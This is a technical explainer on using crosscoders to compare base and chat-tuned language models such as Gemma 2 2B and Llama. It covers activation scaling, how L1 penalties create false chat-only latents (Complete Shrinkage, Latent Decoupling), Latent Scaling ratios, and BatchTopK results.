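Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing except the length of the activations, so that every chat vector is c times as long as the base vector and points the same way. A shared latent's chat decoder then has to be c times as long as its base decoder. For c above 1, its score is

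Δnorm = ½ (1 + (c − 1)/c) = 1 − 1/(2c)

If the chat activations are 10% longer than the base activations, an equally shared latent moves from 0.50 to 0.545. If they are 25% longer, it moves to 0.60, the upper edge of the shared band, even though the two models represent the concept identically.

The model with larger activations also has more influence on training. If the crosscoder explains the same fraction of variance in both models, the chat model accounts for c²/(1 + c²) of the squared error, so improving its reconstruction reduces the loss more. The table gives the size of each effect.

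| Chat length ÷ base length (c) | Chat model's share of squared error | Δnorm of an equally shared latent | R of the same latent | Latent Scaling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 1.10 | 55% | 0.545 | 0.524 | 0.91 |
| 1.25 | 61% | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.80 |
| 1.50 | 69% | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.67 |
| 2.00 | 80% | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.50 |

The last column matters because Latent Scaling is the usual check on Δnorm. It fits the latent's chat direction to each model's activations and divides the base coefficient by the chat coefficient. If the base activations are shorter by a factor of c, the base coefficient shrinks by the same factor and the ratio falls to 1/c. Latent Scaling therefore can't independently check for a scaling problem, though a 10% difference in scale hardly matters when the cut-offs are 0.5 or lower.

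The sparsity rule is sensitive to scale as well. With an L1 penalty, doubling all activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, so the same penalty weight has half the effect. A published weight is therefore a useful starting point only for activations of the same scale. BatchTopK avoids this problem because k fixes the number of active latents. But it ranks latents by their activation times the sum of their two decoder lengths, so a model with larger activations has more influence on which latents stay active. The scale also affects which initial decoder length works best.

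### A shift in the published Gemma results

Minder and colleagues report that the Gemma chat model's activations have larger norms than the base model's, which shifts the Δnorm distribution to the right. They interpret this as the chat model amplifying representations it shares with the base model.

A modest difference in scale between the two models' activations could change the count of chat-only latents a lot, because many of the scores in their BatchTopK crosscoder are close to the cut-off. They list the scores and ranks of 15 of the 134 chat-only latents. The highest score is only 0.953, and the latent ranked 93rd has 0.907. If the chat activations were 10% longer, for example, dividing every chat decoder by 1.1 would remove all latents with scores below 0.909 from the chat-only group, which is at least 42 of the 134. If they were 25% longer, the limit would be 0.92 and at least 93 latents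 would be removed.

Removing them may not be an improvement. The listed latents that would drop out at 10% include one that is active after the model has refused a request and one for requests for detailed information. Both rank among the ten most chat-specific of the 134 latents in one of Latent Scaling's two tests. A fixed cut-off on Δnorm is thus fragile for reasons beyond the scaling of activations, and a ranked list of latents is safer to report than a count.

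A test by Kassem and colleagues suggests how large a shift in relative decoder norm must be to be meaningful. They trained their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so any difference it found was spurious. The relative decoder norms of the latents that could have differed stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, which means each latent's two decoder vectors were within about 3% of each other in length. A 10% difference in scale moves shared latents well outside that range.

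### How the published runs scaled activations

Jiralerspong and Bricken give the clearest rule. They scale each model's activations so that their median length is

√((d₁ + d₂)/2)

where d₁ and d₂ are the widths of the two residual streams. For Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, both widths are 2,304 and the target is 48. The average matters only when the widths differ, as with GPT-OSS-20B (2,880) and the DeepSeek model (4,096), where the common target is about 59. Scaling each model to the square root of its own width would have given targets of 54 and 64, and the wider model would have contributed 59% of the total squared length.

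Kissane and colleagues also scaled each model's activations by a separate factor, but they set the mean length, rather than the median length, to 48. They estimated the factors from 400 sequences.

Minder and colleagues don't mention scaling in their training details. They cannot have scaled the two models' activations to the same average length, because that would have removed the difference they observed. They may have multiplied both sets of activations by the same factor, which would have left the ratio of the average lengths unchanged. Kassem and colleagues adjust decoder vectors with model-specific factors when they steer, which implies that they scaled each model's activations separately in training.

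None of the four groups reports a comparison of scaled and unscaled training, and Jiralerspong and Bricken call their approach standard practice. The FVE figures are weak evidence on whether scaling matters for Gemma. Kissane and colleagues used separate factors, and their crosscoder explained almost the same share of variance in both models. Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder did slightly better on the chat model (84.9% against 83.6% on held-out text), as expected if longer activations received more weight, but their BatchTopK crosscoder did slightly better on the base model. So there is no clear sign that the crosscoders consistently reconstructed the base model's activations less well. It would be risky to rely on this for models whose activations differ in length by a factor of two or more.

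### One common factor or one for each model

Scaling both models' activations by a common factor preserves the ratio between their sizes. If chat-tuning amplified everything by 10%, the decoder lengths will reflect it. But Δnorm then mixes this general amplification with changes to particular concepts, and the model with larger activations still counts more in the loss.

Separate factors balance the loss and bring Δnorm for ordinary shared latents back to about 0.5. They remove the general amplification from the decoder lengths, but it equals the ratio of the two factors, so anyone who saves them can calculate Δnorm in both sets of units. If the crosscoder is trained with a common factor instead, the decoder lengths are just as easy to correct afterward. The best argument for separate factors is that this correction cannot undo the effect of the unequal weights on what the dictionary learned.

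In models such as Gemma and Llama, each layer normalizes the length of the residual-stream vector before processing it. A uniform change in length, such as a 10% increase, therefore has almost no effect on the next layer's input, although an increase does make whatever later layers add to the stream relatively smaller.

Scaling each model's activations by a separate factor can mislead when fine-tuning changes some components more than others. Suppose the base activations have length 1, and fine-tuning leaves them intact but adds a new component of length 0.75 at right angles to them. The chat activations then have length √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25. Scaling both models' activations to equal length shrinks every old concept in the chat model to 0.8 of its base length, and its Δnorm falls to 0.40, the lower edge of the shared band. The old concepts would all seem to have weakened, though none changed.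 A common factor would have kept their Δnorm at 0.50.

If the new component is the same on every token, subtracting each model's mean activation before measuring lengths fixes the problem, and the crosscoder's decoder bias reconstructs that part anyway. If the component varies, the Δnorm histogram is a partial check. Most latents should be shared after ordinary fine-tuning, so the histogram's peak for shared latents should be close to 0.5. A peak at 0.45 after separate scaling suggests that the scaling factors overcorrected.

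The length ratio can also depend on the text. If chat activations are 20% longer than base activations on conversations but the same length on web pages, a single factor for the chat model might correct for a 10% difference everywhere. Shared concepts from conversations would then have a Δnorm of about 0.54 and those from web pages about 0.45. Using a different factor for each type of text would hide a real difference in how the chat model treats them, so it is better to keep one factor per model and report the length ratio separately for web text, chat text and template tokens.

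### Keeping outlier tokens out of the estimate

The very long vectors at the start of a sequence can distort the scaling factors as well as the loss. If the first of every 1,024 vectors is ten times as long as the rest, it raises the mean length by about 0.9% and the root-mean-square length by 4.7%, but leaves the median essentially unchanged. If it is a hundred times as long, the mean rises by almost 10%. Kissane and colleagues excluded the first token from training but included it when they estimated the mean. This probably had little effect on their comparison, because much of the error cancels when both models have similar outliers. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoid the problem by using the median.

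Outliers can also inflate the FVE. In the example with vectors ten times the usual length, one token in 1,024 contributes about 9% of the total squared length. A crosscoder could explain much of that 9% by learning a single latent for the first position. FVE figures are therefore comparable only between runs that exclude the same tokens.

When a token's vector is an outlier in only one of the two models, dropping both models' vectors for that token seems best. If the crosscoder trains on only the other model's vector, the latents active on that token receive a training signal from just one model, which could create the kind of false difference that scaling is supposed to prevent.

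### Converting decoders back before steering

A crosscoder trained on scaled activations has decoder vectors in scaled units, while the language model still works in its original ones. If training multiplied a model's activations by s, the conversion is

d_original = d_scaled / s

The decoder bias is also divided by s. For the encoder, one can either multiply new activations by s before encoding them, or multiply that model's encoder weights by s once and then use raw activations.

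Suppose the median activation length is 150 in the base model and 165 in the chat model, and the target is 48. The scaling factors are then 0.32 and 0.291. A decoder vector of length 1 in scaled units has length 3.1 in the base model's original units and 3.4 in the chat model's. Someone who steers with the unconverted vector will apply less than a third of the intended strength, and might wrongly conclude that the latent has no effect on behaviour.

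Jiralerspong and Bricken apply the model-specific factors when they compare steering across models, as do Kassem and colleagues. Readers need these factors to compare steering strengths from different papers. Kassem and colleagues multiply decoder vectors by values from −200 to 200. Minder and colleagues multiply them by the latent's largest observed activation and then by a further factor, which was 1 for the harmful-request latent and 5 for the stereotype latent. Expressing the added vector as a fraction of the model's median activation length at that layer would make the experiments easier to compare.

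## The L1 penalty and the false differences it creates

Crosscoders originally used an L1 penalty to keep few latents active. This penalty can shrink a latent's base decoder to zero even though the base model has the concept, and it does nothing to keep a shared concept in one latent. In both cases, a concept that existed before fine-tuning gets a chat-only latent.

### Two ways to penalize a pair of decoders

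For one token, the loss of an L1 crosscoder is

L = ½‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ½‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + μ Σ_j f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

where μ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty multiplies each activation by the decoder lengths because the crosscoder could otherwise halve every activation, double every decoder vector and get the same reconstruction at half the cost. Lindsey and colleagues and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave out the two factors of ½, so their penalty weight has to be twice as large for the same effect.

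There is an obvious alternative. An ordinary SAE on the joined activation vectors would penalize the length of the joined decoder:

μ Σ_j f_j √(‖d_j,base‖² + ‖d_j,chat‖²)

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the joint penalty might seem the natural choice and that it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0. They still used the summed penalty in all their experiments, which makes the loss comparable to the total loss of separate SAEs. They recommend the joint penalty only for work that needs neither that comparison nor model-specific latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues add that the summed penalty encourages exclusive latents and that the joint one does not produce them, but they give no figures.

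The summed penalty keeps pushing a short decoder toward zero until it disappears, while the joint penalty pushes less as the decoder gets shorter. Suppose a latent has a chat decoder of length 0.6 and a base decoder of length 0.06. Under the summed penalty, shortening the base decoder slightly reduces the penalty as much as shortening the chat decoder by the same amount. Under the joint penalty, the reduction per unit of activation is only about a tenth as large, and it falls to zero as the base decoder shrinks.

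### Complete Shrinkage

Take a concept that has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and set μ to 0.4. Assume that no other latent overlaps with it and that its activation is 1, so each decoder's length equals its contribution to the reconstruction. Under the summed penalty, the two lengths can be chosen separately:

- The chat length c minimizes ½(1.0 − c)² + 0.4c. The slope is c − 0.6, so the best length is 0.6.
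- The base length b minimizes ½(0.3 − b)² + 0.4b. The slope is b + 0.1, which is positive for every possible length, so the best length is 0.

Δnorm is therefore 1, the same score as for a concept that the base model lacks entirely. The joint penalty instead multiplies both lengths by the same factor, 1 − 0.4/√(1.0² + 0.3²), or about 0.62. The lengths become about 0.62 and 0.19, and Δnorm stays at 0.85 because the ratio between them still matches the real ratio of strengths.

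The next table repeats the calculation for other strengths in the base model, with the chat strength fixed at 1.0.

| Strength in base model | Base decoder, summed penalty | Δnorm, summed penalty | Δnorm, joint penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

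A concept that is at most 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model scores exactly 1, and one that is up to 52% as strong still passes the chat-only cut-off of 0.9. The summed penalty therefore moves a range of intermediate concepts to the end of the scale, which helps to explain the sharp peak of exclusive latents in the early histograms.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this failure Complete Shrinkage in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, a version of the *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* paper. The part of the base activation that the latent should have reconstructed ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. Longer training would not help, because a base decoder of zero minimizes this loss. More examples of the concept would not help either, because they would increase the L1 penalty on a nonzero base decoder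 in the same proportion as the reconstruction error it removes.

The example overstates the effect on strong concepts. With the same penalty of 0.4 and strengths of 10 and 3, the decoders contribute 9.6 and 2.6, and Δnorm is 0.86, compared with 0.85 without the penalty. With squared error, Complete Shrinkage is mainly a problem for concepts whose contribution to the base model is small compared with the penalty weight.

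It matters here whether the code really squares the errors. The formula that Minder and colleagues print for their loss has no squares, and their penalty weight was 0.04 in the first pass through the data and 0.041 in the second. If their code follows that formula, a concept's fate depends on how large the rest of the error is. The base decoder grows from zero only if

½ × (concept's contribution to the base activation) / (length of the base error) > μ

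With μ at 0.041, the penalty eliminates the missing concept's base contribution unless it accounts for more than about 8% of the length of the base error vector. If that vector has a length of 40, the cutoff is about 3.3, far higher than the same weight would produce with squared errors. Someone who copies a published penalty weight should therefore check which form of the loss it came from.

### Latent Decoupling

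The second failure can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose one shared latent has activation α and decoder vectors d_base and d_chat. Its penalty, leaving out μ, is

α(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

Now replace it with two latents that both have activation α. The first keeps only the base decoder and the second keeps only the chat decoder. Their penalty is

α(‖d_base‖ + 0) + α(0 + ‖d_chat‖) = α(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

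The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss is the same. But the first solution has one shared latent, while the second has a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling. The crosscoder can also spread the base model's side of the concept over several other latents, leaving the chat-only latent with no single counterpart.

When the concept is active on exactly the same tokens in both models, splitting it wastes a dictionary entry, so a crosscoder with limited width should still tend to keep it in one latent. The incentive reverses when the tokens only partly overlap. Suppose a concept is active on 100 tokens in both models, on 20 more only in the chat model and on 10 more only in the base model. An accurate description needs three latents, one for each group of tokens. Two latents can give the same reconstruction if one covers all 120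 chat tokens and the other covers all 110 base tokens. If every activation and decoder length is 1, the penalties are as follows.

| Solution | Latents needed | Summed penalty | Joint penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (100 tokens), chat-only (20), base-only (10) | 3 | 230 | 171 |
| Chat-only (120 tokens), base-only (110) | 2 | 230 | 230 |

The summed penalty is the same for both solutions, and the less accurate one frees a latent for another concept. The resulting chat-only latent reflects a real difference on 20 of its 120 tokens, but on the other 100 the base model also has the concept. The joint penalty favours the accurate solution because it penalises a latent shared by both models less.

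So the summed penalty, which Lindsey and colleagues preferred for finding model-specific latents, also penalizes false ones only lightly. Minder and colleagues conclude that it does not bias the crosscoder toward learning better model-only latents. The joint penalty avoids both failures in these small examples, but if Mishra-Sharma and colleagues are right that it produces no exclusive latents, it would also hide real differences. Neither group publishes a comparison of the two L1 penalties on the same pair of models.

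### Deriving the Latent Scaling coefficient

Because Δnorm cannot tell these failures from real differences, a practitioner has to go back to the activations, which is what Latent Scaling does.

Let fᵢ be the latent's activation on token i, d its chat decoder vector and yᵢ the vector to be explained, such as the base model's activation on that token. The method looks for a single number β that makes β fᵢ d as close as possible to yᵢ over all tokens. The total squared error is

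Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d − yᵢ‖² = β² ‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ² − 2β Σᵢ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) + Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖²

This is a parabola in β. Setting its slope to zero gives

β = Σᵢ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

The numerator is large if yᵢ points along the latent's direction when the latent is active. Tokens on which the latent is inactive have fᵢ = 0 and add nothing to either sum. A script can compute both sums in one pass through the data, so no iterative training is necessary.

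The Latent Scaling ratio, near 0 for a latent absent from the base model and near 1 for one equally present in both, is then

ν = β_base / β_chat

### A latent that fires 100 times

Suppose a latent is active on 100 tokens, with an activation of 1 each time and a decoder vector of length 1. In the chat model, the concept is present with magnitude α on all 100 tokens, so

β_chat = 100α / 100 = α

In the base model, it is present with the same magnitude on 80 of them, so

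β_base = 80α / 100 = 0.8α

The ratio ν is 0.8. Even if the base decoder is zero and Δnorm is 1, this latent mostly describes something that the base model also represents. Minder and colleagues point out that in this simple setting, β is the concept's magnitude times the probability that it is present when the latent is active.

The same ratio can arise in other ways. If the concept were present in the base model on all 100 tokens but only 80% as strong, ν would also be 0.8. A low ratio could likewise come from a difference in direction, because the calculation measures only the part of the base activation that lies along the chat decoder. When all activations are equal and nothing else interferes,

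ν = (relative strength) × (share of tokens with the concept) × (cosine similarity of the directions)

For example, a concept that is 90% as strong in the base model, present on 80% of the tokens and represented at a cosine similarity of 0.7 has a ν of about 0.50, so three modest differences can together look like one large difference.

Strong activations affect ν much more than weak ones. Suppose the latent has an activation of 10 on 10 tokens and 1 on the other 90, and the chat model has the concept in those amounts. If the base model has the same amounts on the 90 weak tokens only, β_base is 90/1,090 and ν is 0.08, although the base model has the concept on 90% of the latent's tokens. If the base model has it on the 10 strong tokens only, ν is 0.92. This weighting is sensible if strong activations are the clearest examples of the concept, but it means that ν is not the percentage of the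 latent's tokens on which the base model has the concept.

### The error and reconstruction ratios

A ratio calculated from the whole base activation can flag a false chat-only latent, but it cannot distinguish Complete Shrinkage from Latent Decoupling. Complete Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while Latent Decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, because other latents have supplied it. Minder and colleagues therefore calculate two ratios, one for the error and one for the reconstruction.

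For the error ratio ν_ε, the target is the model's activation minus the decoder bias and the contributions of all *other* latents:

yᵢ = h(xᵢ) − b − Σ_{k≠j} f_k(xᵢ) d_k

The target is the ordinary error plus the latent's own contribution, so computing it doesn't require rerunning the crosscoder for each latent. If the target were the ordinary error alone, a latent that worked perfectly in the chat model would have nothing left to explain there, and β_chat would be close to zero. With the latent's contribution included, β_chat should be close to 1 for such a latent.

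The reconstruction ratio ν_r uses the crosscoder's reconstruction, ĥ_base or ĥ_chat, as its target. The table shows the ideal result for a latent whose concept has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model.

| Situation in the base model | Error ratio ν_ε | Reconstruction ratio ν_r |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage: strength 0.3, base decoder zero | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling: strength 1.0, other latents reconstruct it | 0 | 1 |
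| Properly shared latent, strength 1.0 | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if ν_ε is below 0.2 and ν_r is below 0.5. Both tests are needed because, in the ideal case, each detects only one of the two failures.

The cut-off for ν_r is looser because other base latents often overlap slightly with a latent's direction even when the base model lacks the concept. The decoder bias may also raise ν_r, since it is part of the reconstruction. If the bias adds 0.3 along the latent's direction in both models, a latent with an activation of 1 that is absent from the base model gets a ν_r of 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23.

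The cut-offs of 0.2 for ν_ε and 0.5 for ν_r are conventions with no derivation. One latent, interpreted in the same paper as responding to personal questions, has a ν_r of 0.43 and would fail a cut-off of 0.4. Another, from the paper's L1 crosscoder, is active on complex ethical questions that call for a balanced answer. Its ν_ε of 0.197 barely passes, but its ν_r of 0.59 fails. It may represent a concept that chat-tuning strengthened or extended, which is worth knowing even if the concept is not new.

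In a real L1 crosscoder, the ratios also separate the two failures less cleanly than in the table, because the penalty shrinks the surviving latents too. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1.0 in both models, a separate base-only latent reconstructs it in the base model, and the penalty is 0.4. That latent then supplies only 0.6, leaving 0.4 in the error. The chat-only latent has a ν_r of 1 and a ν_ε of 0.4, so it fails both tests even though only Latent Decoupling occurred. A high ν_r is therefore good evidence of decoupling, but a high ν_ε may have more than one cause.

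### Evidence from Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues calculated both ratios for the 3,176 chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder on 50 million tokens of web and chat text, and used shared latents for comparison. Truly chat-only latents should have reconstruction ratios well below those of shared latents, but 18% of the 3,176 (about 570) had ratios within the central 95% of the shared latents' distribution. Only 3.5% (about 110) were within the central 50%, so most of the overlap is with shared latents with less typical ratios.

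For some latents, the error ratio reached about 0.5, meaning that the base error contained about half as much of the latent as the chat model did. Only 982 of the 3,176 latents had both ratios below 0.6, so at most 31% could have met the stricter cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5. Only 201 had both below 0.4.

Latents that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This fits the finding by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that exclusive latents are unusually active and hard to interpret. They attribute the high activity to competition for a limited number of latents. Complete Shrinkage is a different explanation, and both may be true. Either way, a very active chat-only latent in an L1 crosscoder deserves extra suspicion.

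The decoder vectors provide more direct evidence of Latent Decoupling. Minder and colleagues compared the chat decoders of the chat-only latents with the base decoders of the 1,437 base-only latents and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so chance should not produce any pairs close to 0.9, even among the 4.6 million possible pairs.

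They then checked whether the two latents in each pair were active on the same tokens. They called an activation high if it exceeded 70% of the pair's maximum, and counted how often one latent was high while the other was below 30%. The resulting score is 0 if the two are always high together and 1 if they never are. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in some pairs they were never high at the same time.

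The 109 pairs therefore include different cases. In pairs whose activations overlap substantially, the crosscoder has split one concept in two, as the theory of Latent Decoupling predicts. When the activations hardly overlap, the two models seem to use the same direction on different text, which is a real difference between them but not a new concept.

The 109 pairs show that decoupling happens but are weak evidence of how common it is. They account for only 3.4% of the chat-only latents, but the search would miss any concept that the base model's side spreads over several latents. It also cannot detect Complete Shrinkage, which leaves no counterpart to find.

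Minder and colleagues found similar results when they ran the same tests on a crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same two models. Of its 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% fell within the central 95% of the shared distribution, almost the same share as before, and 1.1% fell within the central half. The error ratios were even higher. Some of its latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones, so it had also captured some real differences. L1 crosscoders for four other pairs of models, including two Llama pairs, also had many false chat-only latents. Kassem and colleagues cite these two failures as their reason for avoiding the L1 penalty, but did not test the penalty themselves.

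### Whether the ratios identify useful latents

A low ratio is of little use if the latent does not affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues tested for this effect by adding half of the 3,176 chat-only latents at a time to the base model's activations and taking the same KL measurement as in their template-token experiment.

Ranking latents by Δnorm did not identify the more important half. Over full responses, the divergence was 0.241 when the half with the highest Δnorm was added and 0.242 when the other half was added, compared with 0.282 when no latents were added. Over tokens 2 to 10 of the response, the half with the lower Δnorm gave a lower divergence, 0.619 against 0.740. Ranking by the two ratios did identify the more important half, most clearly on those early tokens.

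The paper describes four interpretable L1 latents with low ratios: one for requests that need clarification or reinterpretation, one for the limits of the model's knowledge, one for questions about Gemma itself and one for broad questions. All four rank among the best 84 by error ratio, but between 2,558 and 3,143 out of 3,176 by Δnorm. Someone reading the latents from the highest Δnorm down would go through more than 2,500 others before reaching the first of these. Re-ranking the latents of an existing L1 crosscoder with Latent Scaling can therefore make it much more useful without retraining.

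### New concepts and old concepts in new contexts

Latent Scaling uses only the tokens on which the latent is active, so it cannot detect whether the base model represents the same concept on other tokens. Suppose the base model represents refusal on 900 tokens, all in stories where one character turns down another. After chat-tuning, the model still represents refusal on those tokens, and also on 100 new ones where it refuses a harmful request. If the crosscoder learns a separate latent for the 100 new tokens, β_base is 0 on them and the latent passes both tests. The latent is specific to the chat model on those tokens, even though the base model already had the concept of refusal.

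This seems common in practice, judging by the pairs of near-identical latents that are active in different contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced the same effect in synthetic data. They drew all concepts from a common pool, so no concept belonged to only one model, and varied how often each was active in both models at once. Concepts that were rarely active in both became exclusive latents, in similar numbers for the two models. The researchers suggest this could partly explain why their real crosscoders had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents on each side. By contrast, the Gemma crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones.

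An SAE trained only on the chat model has the opposite weakness. It might learn one refusal latent for all 1,000 tokens, and since the base model has the concept on 900 of them, ν would be 0.9. The latent would look shared and the change would be easy to miss. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* makes this point in favour of crosscoders, which learn separate chat-specific latents for such new uses. So a crosscoder can be better at finding this kind of change but still misrepresent it.

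One way to investigate is to project the base model's activations onto the latent's chat direction across the whole dataset, then read the text with the largest projections where the latent is inactive. If the same concept appears there, chat-tuning probably extended an existing concept. Someone has to read the examples because superposition will also produce some large projections unrelated to the concept. Nobody seems to have validated this check for crosscoders.

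The projection test would not help if the base model represents the concept in a different direction, because the projections would be small in that case too. A better test then might be to train a simple classifier on the base model's activations to predict when the latent is active. If the classifier succeeds, the base model contains the information in some form, but it does not necessarily use the same concept. For instance, a classifier might predict a latent for harmful requests just by detecting words related to weapons.

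The published tests also leave the 1,437 base-only latents unchecked, because Minder and colleagues applied Latent Scaling only to the chat-only latents, which they considered the most interesting. The L1 penalty treats the two models symmetrically, so some base-only latents are probably false as well. To test them, one can swap the models, using the base decoder as d and dividing β_chat by β_base. This is particularly worthwhile in a safety audit, where a false base-only latent could lead auditors to conclude that fine-tuning removed a concept the chat model still has.

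## Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK

Latent Scaling can find many of an L1 crosscoder's false chat-only latents, but only after training has produced them. Recent crosscoders mostly replace the L1 penalty with a direct limit on the number of active latents, usually through BatchTopK, and leave the decoder lengths unpenalized.

### Selecting latents across a batch

TopK keeps the k highest-scoring latents on each token and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a training batch of n tokens, keeping the n·k highest scores. Tokens have k active latents on average, but a single token can have more or fewer.

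Minder and colleagues score latent j on token i as

v_ij = f_j(x_i) (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

A latent with an activation of 3 and decoder lengths of 1.0 and 0.2 scores 3 × (1.0 + 0.2) = 3.6. As in the L1 penalty, multiplying by the decoder lengths prevents a latent from gaining an advantage just by rescaling its activation.

Suppose a batch has three tokens and k is 2, so there are six places to fill.

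| Token | Scores of its latents | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 0.9, 0.4 | 2.0, 0.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 1.5 | 5.0, 4.0 | 5.0, 4.0, 3.0, 1.5 |
| C | 3.5, 1.2, 0.8 | 3.5, 1.2 | 3.5 |

TopK drops a score of 3.0 on token B and keeps one of 0.9 on token A. BatchTopK keeps four latents for token B and one for each of the other tokens. The selected latents keep their original activations, and the crosscoder uses them to reconstruct both models' activations. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, with k = 100 and a dictionary of 73,728 latents, BatchTopK keeps 409,600 of about 302 million scores.

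### The threshold used after training

Selecting latents across a batch is awkward after training, because the latents active on a token would depend on which other tokens were in the batch. Minder and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold θ and keep every latent that scores above it. They estimate θ by averaging the lowest selected score in each batch over many training batches. In the example, the lowest selected score is 1.5.

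The threshold needs checking, because a poor estimate changes L0. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, measured the effect in a cross-layer transcoder, a related kind of sparse dictionary that predicts the outputs of a model's MLP blocks (one component of each layer). They estimated a separate threshold for each latent by averaging its lowest surviving activation over the batches in which it was active. Latents tend to be active in bursts, so this average came from the batches where the latent was strongest, and the thresholds were too high. L0 fell from 360 in training to 289 afterwards, and unexplained variance rose from 27.0% to 29.0%.

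Minder and colleagues use one threshold for all latents, so a rarely active latent cannot get an inflated threshold of its own. L0 at this threshold is still worth measuring on held-out text, separately for web pages and chat. If it differs much from k, one can set the threshold θ to the (n·k)-th highest score in a large held-out sample of n tokens.

### Why both kinds of false latent become rarer

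With BatchTopK, the training loss consists of the two reconstruction errors and a small auxiliary term that revives dead latents, so no term favors a shorter decoder. The concept in the earlier example has a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If BatchTopK keeps its latent with an activation of 1, the best base decoder length b minimizes ½(0.3 − b)², so b is 0.3. Δnorm is then 0.85, which matches the real ratio of strengths. Under the L1 penalty, b was 0 and Δnorm was 1.

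BatchTopK discards weak activations, so a crosscoder can miss a concept on tokens where it is faint. Discarding an activation removes the latent from both models' reconstructions, so this alone doesn't make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

BatchTopK favors Latent Decoupling less than the L1 penalty does because it limits the number of active latents, regardless of their decoder lengths. The table uses the earlier example of a concept that is active on partly different tokens in the two models.

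| Solution | Dictionary entries | L1 penalty | Places used under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (100 tokens), chat-only (20), base-only (10) | 3 | 230 | 130 |
| Chat-only (120 tokens), base-only (110) | 2 | 230 | 230 |

The accurate solution frees 100 places for other concepts, which lowers the reconstruction error elsewhere. But it needs one more latent, so a crosscoder with a very narrow dictionary could still learn the two-latent solution.

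The scores also discourage splitting a shared latent into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. A shared latent with an activation of 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 scores 2, while each of the split latents scores 1. With a threshold of 1.5, BatchTopK would keep the shared latent but set both split latents to zero.

The Gemma 2 2B results fit this account. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of near-identical latents in the L1 crosscoder but none in the BatchTopK crosscoder, even though their BatchTopK search was broader and compared chat-only latents with every latent whose Δnorm was below 0.6.

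### Results on five pairs of models

For each of five pairs of models, Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. A latent counts as false in the table if its Latent Scaling ratio is above 0.6. The last three columns give the number of latents whose error and reconstruction ratios are both below a stricter or looser limit.

| Fine-tuned model | Rule | Δnorm ≥ 0.9 | False | Both < 0.2 | Both < 0.4 | Both < 0.6 |
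|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 13 | 201 | 982 |
| | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 301 | 979 | 2,035 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 234 | 765 | 1,594 |
| | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 382 | 1,263 | 2,073 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 24 | 236 | 790 |
| | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 137 | 517 | 1,109 |
| Meditron3 (medical) | L1 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 7 | 21 | 35 |
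| | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 13 | 55 | 158 |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | L1 | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 22 |

The share of false latents is much lower with BatchTopK for all three chat models. Minder and colleagues also report a false rate of 0% for the medical and reasoning models, but only because those crosscoders had no latents above the cut-off. The 11.8% for the small Llama model is imprecise because it comes from two latents out of 17. They calculated the ratios for Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million tokens, compared with 50 million for Gemma, so the ratios of rare latents are probably noisier for Llama 3.1 8B.

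BatchTopK's chat-only group is cleaner but much smaller. For Gemma, 133 of its latents pass the lenient limit of 0.6, compared with about 1,000 in the L1 crosscoder's chat-only group. Someone who examines only latents with a Δnorm of 0.9 or more will therefore see few false differences but could miss many real ones.

A fairer comparison takes equal numbers of latents from each crosscoder. For Gemma, Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest Δnorm. They report that more of the BatchTopK latents had low ratios, whichever cutoff they used to define "low".

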